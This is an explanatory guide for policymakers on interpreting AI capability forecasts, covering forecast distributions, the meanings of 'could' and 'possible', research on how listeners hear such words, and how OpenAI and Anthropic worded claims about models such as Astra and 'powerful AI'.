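# Possible or Likely: Reading AI Capability Forecasts and Presenting Them to Policymakers

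## What a capability forecast says

An AI capability forecast is a judgment about when, if ever, an AI system will be able to do a specific task, such as running a research project from the first question to the written result. AI companies, academic researchers, forecasting platforms and policy institutes all publish such forecasts. Officials often encounter one as a single sentence. A typical example is the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the defense news site Defense One: experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

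The forecast has the form "AI could do X by 2028". Three forecasters could all sign that sentence without saying anything false, even if one gives X a 5% chance of happening by then, another 30% and the third 70%. The forecaster at 5% would need odds of 19 to 1 before betting on X, while the one at 70% expects X to happen. An official who has only the sentence cannot tell which probability the forecaster had in mind.

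Real experts' forecasts differ by at least this much. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes a survey that asked experts when it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations. The median expert thought this 20% likely by 2048. A quarter gave it less than 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Every expert whose answer was above zero could agree with the statement "AI could automate all work by 2048".

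The X in such a sentence is a *capability milestone*, a stated ability of an AI system, defined clearly enough that people could agree on whether a system has it. A *timeline* is a forecast of when a capability milestone will be reached. In conversation, the word usually refers to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Forecast dates vary with the definition of AGI used.

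A sentence built on "could" or "may" is a *possibility claim*. It means that nothing known rules the outcome out, and it gives no probability. A *probability estimate* is a number or range for how likely an outcome is by a stated date. Forecasters often give both together. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies could automate the whole AI research process "any year now", and put the chance at about 50% by the end of 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo once forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He made the "could" claim on behalf of his team and offered the number as his personal guess. Colleagues can easily agree on a possibility claim even if their estimates differ, which is one reason joint statements often contain "could".

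### One forecast in full

A single estimate still leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Readers can't tell from "50% by the end of 2028" whether the other half of the probability falls mostly in 2029 or is spread over a century. The complete statement is a *forecast distribution*, which gives the forecaster's probabilities for all arrival dates, including "never".

The table below shows a hypothetical forecaster's views on an imaginary milestone, M. All dates for M refer to the end of the year.

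| Period | Chance that M arrives in this period | Chance that M has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 10% | 40% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (on average 4% a year) | 70% |
| 2036–2050 | 20% (on average 1.3% a year) | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | |

The numbers are invented, but the shape is realistic. *Broad timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a different milestone from the one in the Senate testimony. The distribution peaks in 2028, but the cumulative probability is only 27% by then. It crosses 50% in 2030, and the distribution's tail runs past 2050.

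The right-hand column holds the *cumulative probability*, the probability that the milestone has been reached by a given date. It cannot fall as the years pass, and for M it can reach 100% only if the forecaster rules out "never". Subtracting the previous year's cumulative probability from each year's gives the middle column. M has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, so the chance that it arrives during 2028 is 30% − 10% = 20%.

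Subtraction gives the probability for any period. Ord split Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The same split for M gives 30%, about 28%, about 13% and about 29%, assuming the probability in the longer periods is spread evenly over their years.

The *modal year* is the most probable year of arrival. For M it is 2028, at 20%. No later year can be more probable, because 2031–2035 holds only 20% in total, and so does 2036–2050. When a forecast is spread over many years, even the most probable one can have a low probability. There is an 80% chance that M does not arrive in 2028, and a 70% chance that it has not arrived by the end of that year.

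The *median date* is the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. M's cumulative probability reaches 50% at the end of 2030, two years after the end of the modal year. This gap is common in AI forecasts because a milestone can't arrive much earlier than the peak but can arrive any amount later. Confusing the two dates can make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they haven't. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complains of press coverage that compared the old modal year from its AI 2027 scenario with new medians.

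A *percentile* extends the idea of the median to other probabilities. M's 10th percentile is the end of 2027, because 10% of the probability lies before that date, and its 90th percentile is the end of 2050. The 80% interval between them is 23 years wide, with a 10% chance that M comes before it and a 10% chance that M comes after it or never. Some percentiles may not exist. If a forecaster gave "never" a probability of 15%, the forecast would have no 90th percentile, and if they gave it 60%, there would be no median date.

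Percentiles also show how much forecasters disagree. The 2023 discussion *AI Timelines* set out the views of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Their median forecasts for when AI could do 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Ord found that their full distributions overlapped a lot, because each of them gave real weight to years that another thought most likely. Comparing only the medians would therefore exaggerate their disagreement.

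The *mean*, or expected date, is the familiar average, and here it breaks down. To compute it, one multiplies every arrival date by its probability and adds the results:

mean = (2027 × 10%) + (2028 × 20%) + (2029 × 10%) + … + ("never" × its probability)

"Never" is not a date, so it can't be multiplied by its probability. The mean is undefined whenever "never" has a probability above zero. Treating "never" as infinitely far away only makes the mean infinite.

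If a forecast leaves out "never", its mean can be calculated but still isn't very useful. Suppose M's forecaster is sure that M will come eventually and puts the last 10% in the year 2100. If we use 2027 for the top row and the middle year of each longer period, the mean is about 2039. If the forecaster moves that 10% to the year 2500, the mean rises to about 2079, although the forecaster's views about the first five decades of this century have not changed. The median is the end of 2030 in both cases.

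The same problem arose in an early expert survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked respondents for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing. They could answer with any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". In one group, the median answer for the 50% year was 2048 and the mean was 2092. A few very distant answers raised the mean, and nobody could offset them by choosing a year equally far in the past. The survey's mean is taken across respondents, while the mean for M is taken across one forecaster's possible dates, but a long tail makes the mean later in both cases.

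### Three true sentences about M

A single forecaster's distribution, made at one moment, supports several accurate summaries. M is possible by 2027, since the forecaster gives that a 10% chance. The most likely year for M to arrive is 2028. M is as likely as not to arrive by 2030. A minister who read these on three different days could reasonably conclude that three experts disagreed, or that one expert kept pushing the date back. The same forecast also supports "M will probably not have arrived by the end of 2028", which sounds like it contradicts the other three.

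Ord thinks a substantial amount of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. Those who are excited or alarmed by AI talk about the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much. More conservative commentators talk about the following decade or two because more of the probability lies there. On his own distribution, which has its median at 2038, both groups are right. His explanation can't account for all the disagreement, because experts in the AI Impacts survey gave very different probabilities for the same date.

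The same speaker can refer to different parts of a distribution at different times. Ord quotes two statements by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026–2027. A month later he wrote that a similar milestone would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly no later than 2030. "Most likely" might mean the peak of his distribution or a probability above 50%. "Possibly" fits either reading, as well as many lower probabilities. The phrase about 2030 is the most informative of the three because it puts a date near the top of the cumulative curve.

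### A published forecast

In *My AI Opinions* (June 11, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. These three years are the *quartiles* of his distribution, which divide it into four equally likely parts.

The four parts cover unequal lengths of time. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his first 25% covers about a year and a half. The next 25% covers seven years, at an average of 3.6% a year, and the 25% after that covers eleven years, at 2.3% a year. The final 25% covers everything after 2045, including never. Alexander can therefore think AGI quite possible within eighteen months and also think it three times as likely that AGI will come later or never, and a headline could accurately quote him for either view.

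Alexander gives different reasons for different parts of the range. He thinks the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete would take AI past human-level performance around the early end of his range. AI that speeds up AI research could bring the date forward further, and he calls the size of that effect one of the biggest blank spots in his model. A shortage of computing power, or a weakness in current AI that its other faults now hide, would delay it. His main reason for dates past 2045 is the chance that he is fundamentally wrong about everything. An official who disagrees with him can say which reason is mistaken and which part of the distribution should change, which would not be possible if he had said only that AI "could" reach that level.

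Quartiles lose some detail. A reader can't work out Alexander's most likely year from his three numbers, or how he splits the last 25% between "late" and "never". In the same format, M would be 25% by about the autumn of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by about the autumn of 2039, again assuming an even spread within each period. A reader couldn't tell from those figures that 2028 was the most likely year, but an official would still learn far more from them than from "possible by 2027".

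### Who makes these forecasts, and how officials hear them

Developers such as Amodei forecast the technology they are building. Researchers mostly contribute through surveys. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in Sarma and colleagues' RAND review of the field for US policymakers, had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Forecasting platforms pool many people's predictions and update them continuously. On Metaculus, the best known of these platforms, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Its definition of AGI is less demanding than many others. Modelers calculate a date from assumptions about computing power and the pace of research, or extend a measured trend. Cotra's 2020 model, which compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, had a median of around 2050. Later versions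 with newer data give earlier dates.

These forecasts reach governments by several routes. Some forecasters testify, as Kokotajlo did, and policy institutes such as RAND write directly for agencies and legislators. Some forecasters have also worked in government. Paul Christiano led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. The published summary of his November 2026 lectures, Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes much faster capability gains as "likely" within a year or two and billions of superhuman AI agents as something that "could" follow soon. In December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that advocacy groups, technical experts and industry leaders were urging Congress to intervene.

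A forecast reaches policymakers fastest through a public post. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that one Sunday in November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on social media that "Superintelligence is arriving". The sentence contains no date or probability. The same day, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and said that this could not wait until 2027.

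## Working out what a "possible" claim asserts

Speakers use "could", "may" and "possible" in at least four senses, and each commits them to a different claim. An official who hears that AI could do X by 2028 needs to find out which sense the speaker means before deciding how much weight to give the forecast.

### Four senses of "possible"

The speaker may mean only that no law of logic or physics forbids X. For example, human brains are physical systems that do research, so physics does not forbid physical systems from doing research. That is a good reply to someone who thinks machines can never do it. But it applies equally to 2028 and 2128, so it gives almost no information about dates.

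More often, "could" means that nothing the speaker knows rules X out. Philosophers call this *epistemic possibility*, and it can differ from what is really possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or disproved. A mathematician can truly say that the conjecture may be true and that it may be false, although one of the two is mathematically impossible. In the same way, "AI could do X by 2028" can correctly describe what people know even if an obstacle that nobody has found yet already puts X out of reach by then.

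In a stronger sense, "could" also means that X is probable enough to deserve attention. Some philosophers define an outcome as possible only if its probability reaches some threshold above zero. Others, such as Dougherty and Rysiew, think that almost anything is possible strictly speaking, but that people who mention a possibility imply that they have a good reason to take it seriously. *Probabilistic semantics for epistemic modals* (2021) describes a similar dispute among linguists, between the traditional view that "might" expresses a bare possibility and a newer view that it makes a claim about probability. On any of these views, a witness who tells a committee that AI could automate research by 2028 has probably conveyed more than "this isn't excluded", but the committee doesn't know how much more.

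Finally, the speaker may have a specific probability in mind and use "could" as shorthand for it. The forecaster who gave the imaginary milestone M a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 might say "M could arrive by 2028".

### Whose knowledge counts

If "possible" means "not ruled out by what we know", whether a "possible" claim is true depends on who "we" are. The philosopher Keith DeRose showed this in 1991 with a medical example, which Kochiras (2006) discusses in *Belief Contexts and Epistemic Possibility*. John has symptoms that suggest cancer, and his doctor runs a test that can rule cancer out but can't confirm it. The test rules it out, but only the doctor has seen the result. John's wife, Jane, tells a relative that it is possible John has cancer. The doctor tells a colleague that it is impossible. Both statements are true, because Jane is going by what the family knows and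 the doctor is going by the test.

AI developers test their models for weeks before release, so they often know whether a new model has some ability while an outside analyst can still truthfully say that it could have it.

Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that information people could easily obtain matters too. In his example, the mate of a salvage ship makes mistakes while working from an old log and concludes that a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log would show that the wreck is at least thirty miles further south. Hacking thought it was false to say that the wreck may be in the bay. He proposed that something is possible only if nobody knows that it is false and no practicable investigation would show that it is.

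Paul Teller objected that an expectant father can truly say his child may be a boy and may be a girl, even though a medical test would settle the question. Kochiras also rejects Hacking's verdict on the mate. She thinks the log shows that the ship could not physically have reached the bay, which is different from what was possible as far as the mate knew. DeRose's own definition keeps Hacking's condition, but which investigations count depends on the context.

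An official can use the example without settling the dispute. A possibility claim is worth more if the speaker has looked for evidence against it, so it helps to ask what the speaker checked. An adviser who says a model could design a virus but has not read its published tests is in much the same position as the mate.

### How possibility behaves

Possibility claims follow different rules from probabilities, and many arguments about AI timelines go wrong because people mix the two up.

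"AI could automate research by 2028" and "AI might not automate research by 2028" can both be true, so someone who answers the first claim with the second has not disagreed with it. Probabilities are more restrictive because the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. A forecaster who gives AI a 60% chance of automating research by 2028 therefore disagrees with one who gives it 30%.

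The philosopher Seth Yalcin pointed out that it makes no sense to say "suppose that it is raining and it might not be raining", even though rain may well be uncertain. To explain this, *Epistemic Modals* (Yalcin, 2007) offers a new account of what "might" means and extends it to words for probability. Likewise, an agency that supposes AI will automate research by 2028 has to set its doubt aside within the planning exercise, so it should record the probability of the assumption separately.

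Two events that are each possible may not be possible together. Company A could be the first to reach M, and so could company B, but they can't both be first. Even when events are compatible, knowing that each is possible gives a reader little idea of how likely they are to all happen. With probabilities, a reader can see how much each extra step lowers the chance of the whole story. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A briefing could therefore describe every step as "likely" even though the whole story probably won't happen.

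Moving the date later never makes a true possibility claim false. If M could arrive by 2027, it could arrive by 2030, because any arrival by 2027 is also an arrival by 2030, but the reverse does not hold. Cumulative probability also can't fall as the date moves later, but it shows how much the extra time matters. M's forecaster gives it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030, while "M could arrive" is true for both dates.

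A claim that something could happen is not refuted just because it doesn't happen. Hacking made this point with a lottery, in a passage that the blog left-over-junk (2009) reprints in *抜粋:ハッキング (1967) より認識的可能性の箇所(付け足しアリ)*. A man buys a ticket and loses. It would be absurd to say afterwards that his winning had only seemed possible. But if the lottery was rigged so that only its owners could win, his winning had only seemed possible. Likewise, even if M has not arrived by 2028, a critic who wants to refute "M could arrive by 2027" must show that something already ruled it out when the speaker made the claim.

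A probability estimate is easier to test against events than a claim that something is possible. Suppose one forecaster gave M a 90% chance of arriving by 2027, another gave it 10%, and M did not arrive. The first had given that result a probability of 10% and the second 90%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favor the second by 9 to 1. The result does not prove either of them wrong. If both had said only that M "could" arrive, the result would not help anyone choose between them.

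### What evidence each claim needs

A claim that something is possible requires only that no known barrier rules it out, so the less someone knows, the easier such claims are to support. At the start of an investigation, a detective can truthfully say that any of a dozen people could be the killer, and the list shrinks as evidence comes in. Similarly, someone who knows little about AI can truthfully say that it could do many things.

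A forecaster who gives M a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030 needs evidence that favors those numbers over others for those particular years. The evidence might be a measured trend, a *base rate* (how often similar milestones have arrived on time), or a model that links progress to computing power. Knowing less makes it easier to say that M "could" happen, but harder to defend a specific probability.

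Climate scientists have faced this problem because their models often can't support reliable probabilities. In *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz asked how they should decide which outcomes to call possible. If they include only outcomes shown to be consistent with current knowledge, they may leave out dangers that nobody has studied. If they include everything they haven't refuted, the list becomes too long to use. Betz proposed reporting the two groups separately. Joel Katzav argued in 2014 that scientists who assess climate models should usually aim to show that a scenario is a real possibility and, as far as they can, how remote it is.

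Betz's distinction applies to AI forecasts. One speaker may say that AI could automate research by 2028 because they have worked out a route and checked each step against what is known about chips, data and current systems. Another may say it because nobody has proved otherwise. The first claim took more work and deserves more attention, but it still doesn't establish how likely the outcome is, because a route can be consistent with everything known and still be very unlikely.

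### A procedure for reading the sentence

A reader can analyze a forecast by identifying its modal word (such as "could" or "will"), its date, its milestone, and any condition or number. The Defense One headline quoted earlier, that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", has a modal word, "may", and a date, next year. It names a milestone, superintelligent AI, without defining it, and gives no condition or number.

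The next step is to ask the speaker, "What probability would make you withdraw this sentence?" A speaker who would withdraw it only at zero is making a bare possibility claim. One who would withdraw it below 10% thinks the outcome deserves attention from roughly that probability upward. One who would withdraw it below 50% is making a prediction. The answer is a minimum, and someone whose minimum is 10% may believe the outcome is 80% likely, so the reader should then ask for the speaker's actual estimate.

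The table below applies the procedure to six common phrases and gives their usual meanings. Listeners often take them to mean something else, as the next section shows.

| Phrase | What it usually commits the speaker to | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| "could by 2028" | Nothing the speaker knows rules it out | How likely is it by then? |
| "as soon as 2028" | 2028 is the earliest date the speaker takes seriously | By what date is it as likely as not? |
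| "plausible by 2028" | The speaker can describe a way it might happen | How likely is each step? |
| "on track for 2028" | Progress at the current pace would reach it by 2028 | Which trend, and how likely is it to last? |
| "cannot rule out" | The speaker does not have the evidence to exclude it | What did you test, and what result would have excluded it? |
| "we expect" | It is more likely than not | By when, and how sure are you? |

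"Plausible" needs particular care because writers switch between its senses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, uses the word in its criteria for tracking a type of risk. There, it means that somebody can identify a causal path to severe harm. A few pages later, the framework covers any deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold. That sounds like a minimum probability, but OpenAI does not give a figure.

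A claim that X is "on track" depends on a trend continuing. Suppose a speaker thinks the trend has a 60% chance of continuing to 2028, and that X has a 90% chance of following if it does. The speaker can be certain that the trend has held so far, and so call X "on track", while giving it only a 54% chance (60% × 90%) of arriving that way.

"We expect" is a real prediction, but it can be impossible to check. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it expects models "to soon drive most security work". OpenAI would presumably withdraw that sentence if it thought the outcome improbable. But "soon" is not a date, and "drive most security work" is vague enough that two people could disagree about whether it has happened.

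### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. A model counts as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

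The procedure gives a clear reading of the announcement. The modal phrase is "cannot rule out", and the milestone is unusually well defined. For unknown flaws, the framework adds the condition that the model has tools to work with. The announcement gives no probability, so it would have been true whether OpenAI's estimate was 5% or 90%. The date is the present, because OpenAI was unsure what Astra could already do. The announcement was therefore not a forecast, and more testing could settle the matter.

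The announcement was informative. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, the level below Critical, and it could no longer be sure that the new model belonged there.

OpenAI was in a similar position to John's doctor after a positive result. A good score on the early tests didn't settle the question, so more tests were needed. But a poor score would have been less decisive than John's negative result, because OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

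Small changes in wording made the claim sound stronger. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted "cannot rule out" correctly but also called "critical" a "designation" that had prompted new precautions, so a quick reader could conclude that OpenAI had already put Astra in the Critical category. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) kept the doubt in its headline with the word "potential". On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it had "determined that Astra may have" Critical capabilities. OpenAI had determined only that this was still possible, but the word "determined" makes the statement sound final.

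The actual designation came on September 1. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold, the first model it had placed there. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

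This evidence supports a much stronger claim than the one OpenAI made in August, though it still involves judgment. OpenAI ran the assessment itself. The detailed examples come from browser software and one operating system, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems.

OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule the capability out. That would have been true even if later tests had shown that Astra fell short, so the designation did not make the announcement a successful prediction. It would, however, count somewhat in favor of an outside observer who had put the probability at 80% that month, and against one who had put it at 10%.

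### Acting on a possibility

OpenAI took precautions in August, before it knew whether Astra had the capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began to monitor all use of the model with tools. Previously, it had required this monitoring only for training and evaluation.

None of this required OpenAI to think that Astra was probably Critical. Some safety rules have the form "take this precaution unless you can rule the danger out", and a possibility claim is enough to trigger them. The people who write such a rule weigh probabilities and costs in advance. Suppose a pause costs $100 million and would prevent an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 0.1%, so the company can reasonably pause while believing that the attack almost certainly won't happen. These figures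 are invented, but OpenAI's framework defines severe harm on a similar scale, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The framework also requires stronger claims for more drastic steps. A "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold is enough to require testing. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross one. The framework reserves the most drastic step, halting development, for models that reach Critical before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

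If the mere possibility of Critical capabilities triggers a rule, a company that has run no tests would have to take precautions with every model it builds, because it could not rule those capabilities out. The rule is useful only if the company tests its models and some pass, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

An official who read about the pause in August could reasonably infer that OpenAI took the danger seriously enough to accept delays, but not that OpenAI thought Astra probably had the capability. OpenAI did not say that until September.

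## How "could" is heard and repeated

Most people who hear that AI "could" do something by 2028 never get to ask the speaker how likely it is, so they assume a probability themselves, often without noticing. Psychologists have measured the probabilities people tend to assume, which can be several times higher than the one the speaker had in mind.

### What speakers mean and what listeners hear

Researchers used to study words like "possible" by asking people to translate them into numbers, and people typically put "possible" at about 50%. Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova (2014), in *Verbal Probabilities*, instead showed people a range of outcomes and asked which one the word fits. Psychologists call this the "which outcome" method.

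In a typical task, participants see a bar chart of how long a sample of laptop batteries lasted. The times range from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and the most common is 2.5 hours. Participants then complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last for … hours". They most often choose 3.5 hours, although only 5–10% of the batteries lasted that long. When "certain" replaces "possible", they tend to choose 1.5 hours, which every battery in the sample reached.

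Someone who hears the sentence has not seen the chart. If they take "possible" to mean about 50%, they will think half the batteries last 3.5 hours. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) reviews a decade of such results. The preference for the ends of the range is called the *extremity effect*.

People can misunderstand "possible" even when they chose the word themselves. In a 2017 study by Juanchich and Sirota, participants looked at a distribution of forecasts for sea-level rise and said that a rise of 45 cm, which had a frequency of 10%, was "possible". When the researchers later asked them how likely that rise was, they put it at 50%.

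Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found the same pattern with verbs. In four experiments, people looked at distributions and wrote natural sentences containing "can" or "will". They wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5 hours, often adding "up to". The pattern was the same for good and bad outcomes. In a fifth experiment, people who read such sentences took "can" to mean "possible", but still thought the outcomes it described were probable. Teigen and Filkuková call this a communication paradox, because most speakers use "can" for outcomes that are quite unlikely.

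Speakers may think of the number as the edge of a range. In a 2013 study by Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, participants who could add "at least" or "at most" did so, writing that a battery was certain to last "at least" 1.5 hours and attaching "at most" to the maximum. When Teigen and colleagues asked listeners to infer the whole range from a single sentence, the listeners seemed partly aware that speakers describe the top of it.

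The end of the range a speaker mentions depends on what the listener cares about. In one of the 2014 experiments, people told a would-be landlord the highest rent a flat could fetch and a would-be tenant the lowest. When the subject is speed, the extreme outcome is a small number, because the fastest runner takes the least time. AI timelines are also about speed, so speakers will naturally use "could" with the earliest year they take seriously.

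A forecaster gives the imaginary milestone M a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. The forecaster says, truthfully, that M could arrive by the end of 2027. A listener who takes "could" to mean "about 50%" now has a probability for 2027 that is five times the forecaster's and a median date that is three years earlier.

The experiments described here were about batteries, shrinking jeans, rents and the sea level, not AI forecasts, and the 2023 experiments recruited members of the public through online panels. Applying the results to how officials hear AI timelines is therefore an inference. It is a reasonable one, since the effect has appeared in British, American and Norwegian samples and at all levels of skill with numbers. But an official at a briefing can ask a follow-up question, which the participants could not.

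### Where the effect stops

In most of the early studies, the researchers chose the word and participants supplied only the number. Juanchich and colleagues let 114 British residents choose both. They gave them the battery chart and a similar one for jeans that shrink in the wash, with a sentence that had two blanks: "It is … that the battery in a Comfor computer will last for … hours."

Most people chose the middle outcome, which was also the most common, and called it "likely" or "expected". Only 15% of the sentences named an extreme outcome. The task confused some participants, and the researchers had to discard more than a quarter of the answers. But when they gave 121 Americans drop-down lists instead of blanks, about 80% again chose outcomes that weren't extreme.

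The extremity effect therefore occurs with particular words. In a further experiment with lopsided charts, 44% of the people who chose "possible", "unlikely" or "certain" for the battery named an extreme outcome, compared with 1% of everyone else. The first group had only nine people, so the 44% figure is rough. A forecaster choosing their own words would probably describe the middle of their distribution. But an interviewer who asks "How soon could AI do this?" chooses the word for them, as the early experimenters did, and is likely to get an early date.

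People overestimated middle outcomes too. In the first experiment, they gave their chosen outcome a 64% chance on average, about twice its real frequency. A later experiment with 225 people helps to explain why. Those who predicted that the battery's life would fall within the most common interval on the chart overestimated the chance of this by almost 40 percentage points. Yet when asked how many of the 145 batteries had lasted that long, they were almost exactly right. They had read the chart correctly and went wrong only when they turned it into a probability. A speaker who replaces "could" with "likely" should therefore still expect some exaggeration.

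The high estimates aren't explained by people reading "the battery will likely last 2.5 hours" as "at least 2.5 hours", which would make a high probability correct. Juanchich and colleagues asked 91 people what such sentences meant. For the battery, 70% chose "about 2.5 hours", 21% "at least" and 9% "at most". For the jeans, 84% chose "about". Those who chose "at least" or "at most" did not give significantly higher probabilities than the rest.

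That experiment tested only "likely". AI forecasts often use phrases like "by 2028" or "as soon as 2028", which show that the year is one end of a range. Readers may understand these phrases better than a bare number and so know which years the claim covers, but they would still not know how probable those years are.

The last experiments help explain why extreme claims spread. Of 86 people who saw the battery chart, 84% judged "It is possible that a Comfor battery will last 3.5 hours" to be a correct description of it, so a speaker who says this is following normal usage. Another 93 people ranked statements about the average, the minimum and the maximum, all worded with equal certainty. They rated the maximum most interesting but the average slightly more useful. A third group ranked statements that also differed in certainty. About half ranked the statement with "will" first for both interest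 and usefulness, and the one with "possible" came third of four.

A journalist with the same preferences would pick the most extreme date from an interview and report it with a more confident verb. The experiments don't prove that journalists do this, because the participants were thinking about buying a laptop, but the AI coverage described below contains several examples.

### Detail makes a forecast sound likelier

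Forecasters often explain a possibility with a story about how it might happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that extra detail can make an outcome seem more probable when it should seem less so. They asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although the longer story cannot be more probable, because relations are suspended in every case where it comes true.

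Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. In a study published in 1978, John Carroll asked some people to picture Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election and others to picture Gerald Ford winning. Each group rated the result it had pictured as more likely than the other group did.

Scenarios such as AI 2027, which describes the arrival of superhuman AI step by step, give readers many details to picture. Readers may reasonably raise their estimate of a milestone's probability if a scenario shows a route to it that they had not thought of. But the whole story can never be more probable than its ending, however convincing each step sounds.

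### One claim in four documents

The experiments show how a listener can turn "could" into "probably". Organizations sometimes make the same change in writing, and a well-documented example comes from Anthropic.

The claim began in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI might do. The essay describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. Amodei wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but that there were "ways it could take much longer", as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reported both the early date and the caveat, and concluded that Amodei had no clear timeline.

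On March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. The company wrote that, "based on current research trajectories," it anticipated that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "We anticipate" sounds like a prediction, but Anthropic anticipates only that something *could* happen. The sentence also omits the warning that it might take much longer. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic states much more firmly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029.

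Anthropic also put a summary of the filing on its website, where the sentence became "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", credited to *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay's "could" has become "expect" and "will", and its "I think" has become "we". The summary also drops "as early as", which turns the start of the range into the predicted date, and narrows the filing's "2027" to "early 2027".

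The essay alone is consistent with Amodei giving powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving by early 2027, but an official who read only the web summary would conclude that Anthropic gave it a chance of more than 50%.

The summary may still describe what Amodei believed when Anthropic wrote it. He had called 2026–2027 "most likely" for a similar milestone in January 2025 (see the first section). If the summary does reflect his view at the time, that view had become firmer since the essay, and the summary cites the wrong document for it. Either way, a reader who followed the citation would find a weaker claim in the essay.

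Ten months later, in January 2026, Amodei went back to "could", writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but might also take much longer. He presented this as a restatement of the 2024 essay, but the earliest date had moved from 2026 to about 2027. The change is hard to notice because each version gives only a distance from the present.

| Document | Wording about the early date | Wording about a later date |
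|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | "could take much longer" |
| Anthropic's filing, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | "will be built during this Administration" |
| Anthropic's web summary | "we expect", in "late 2026 or early 2027" | none |
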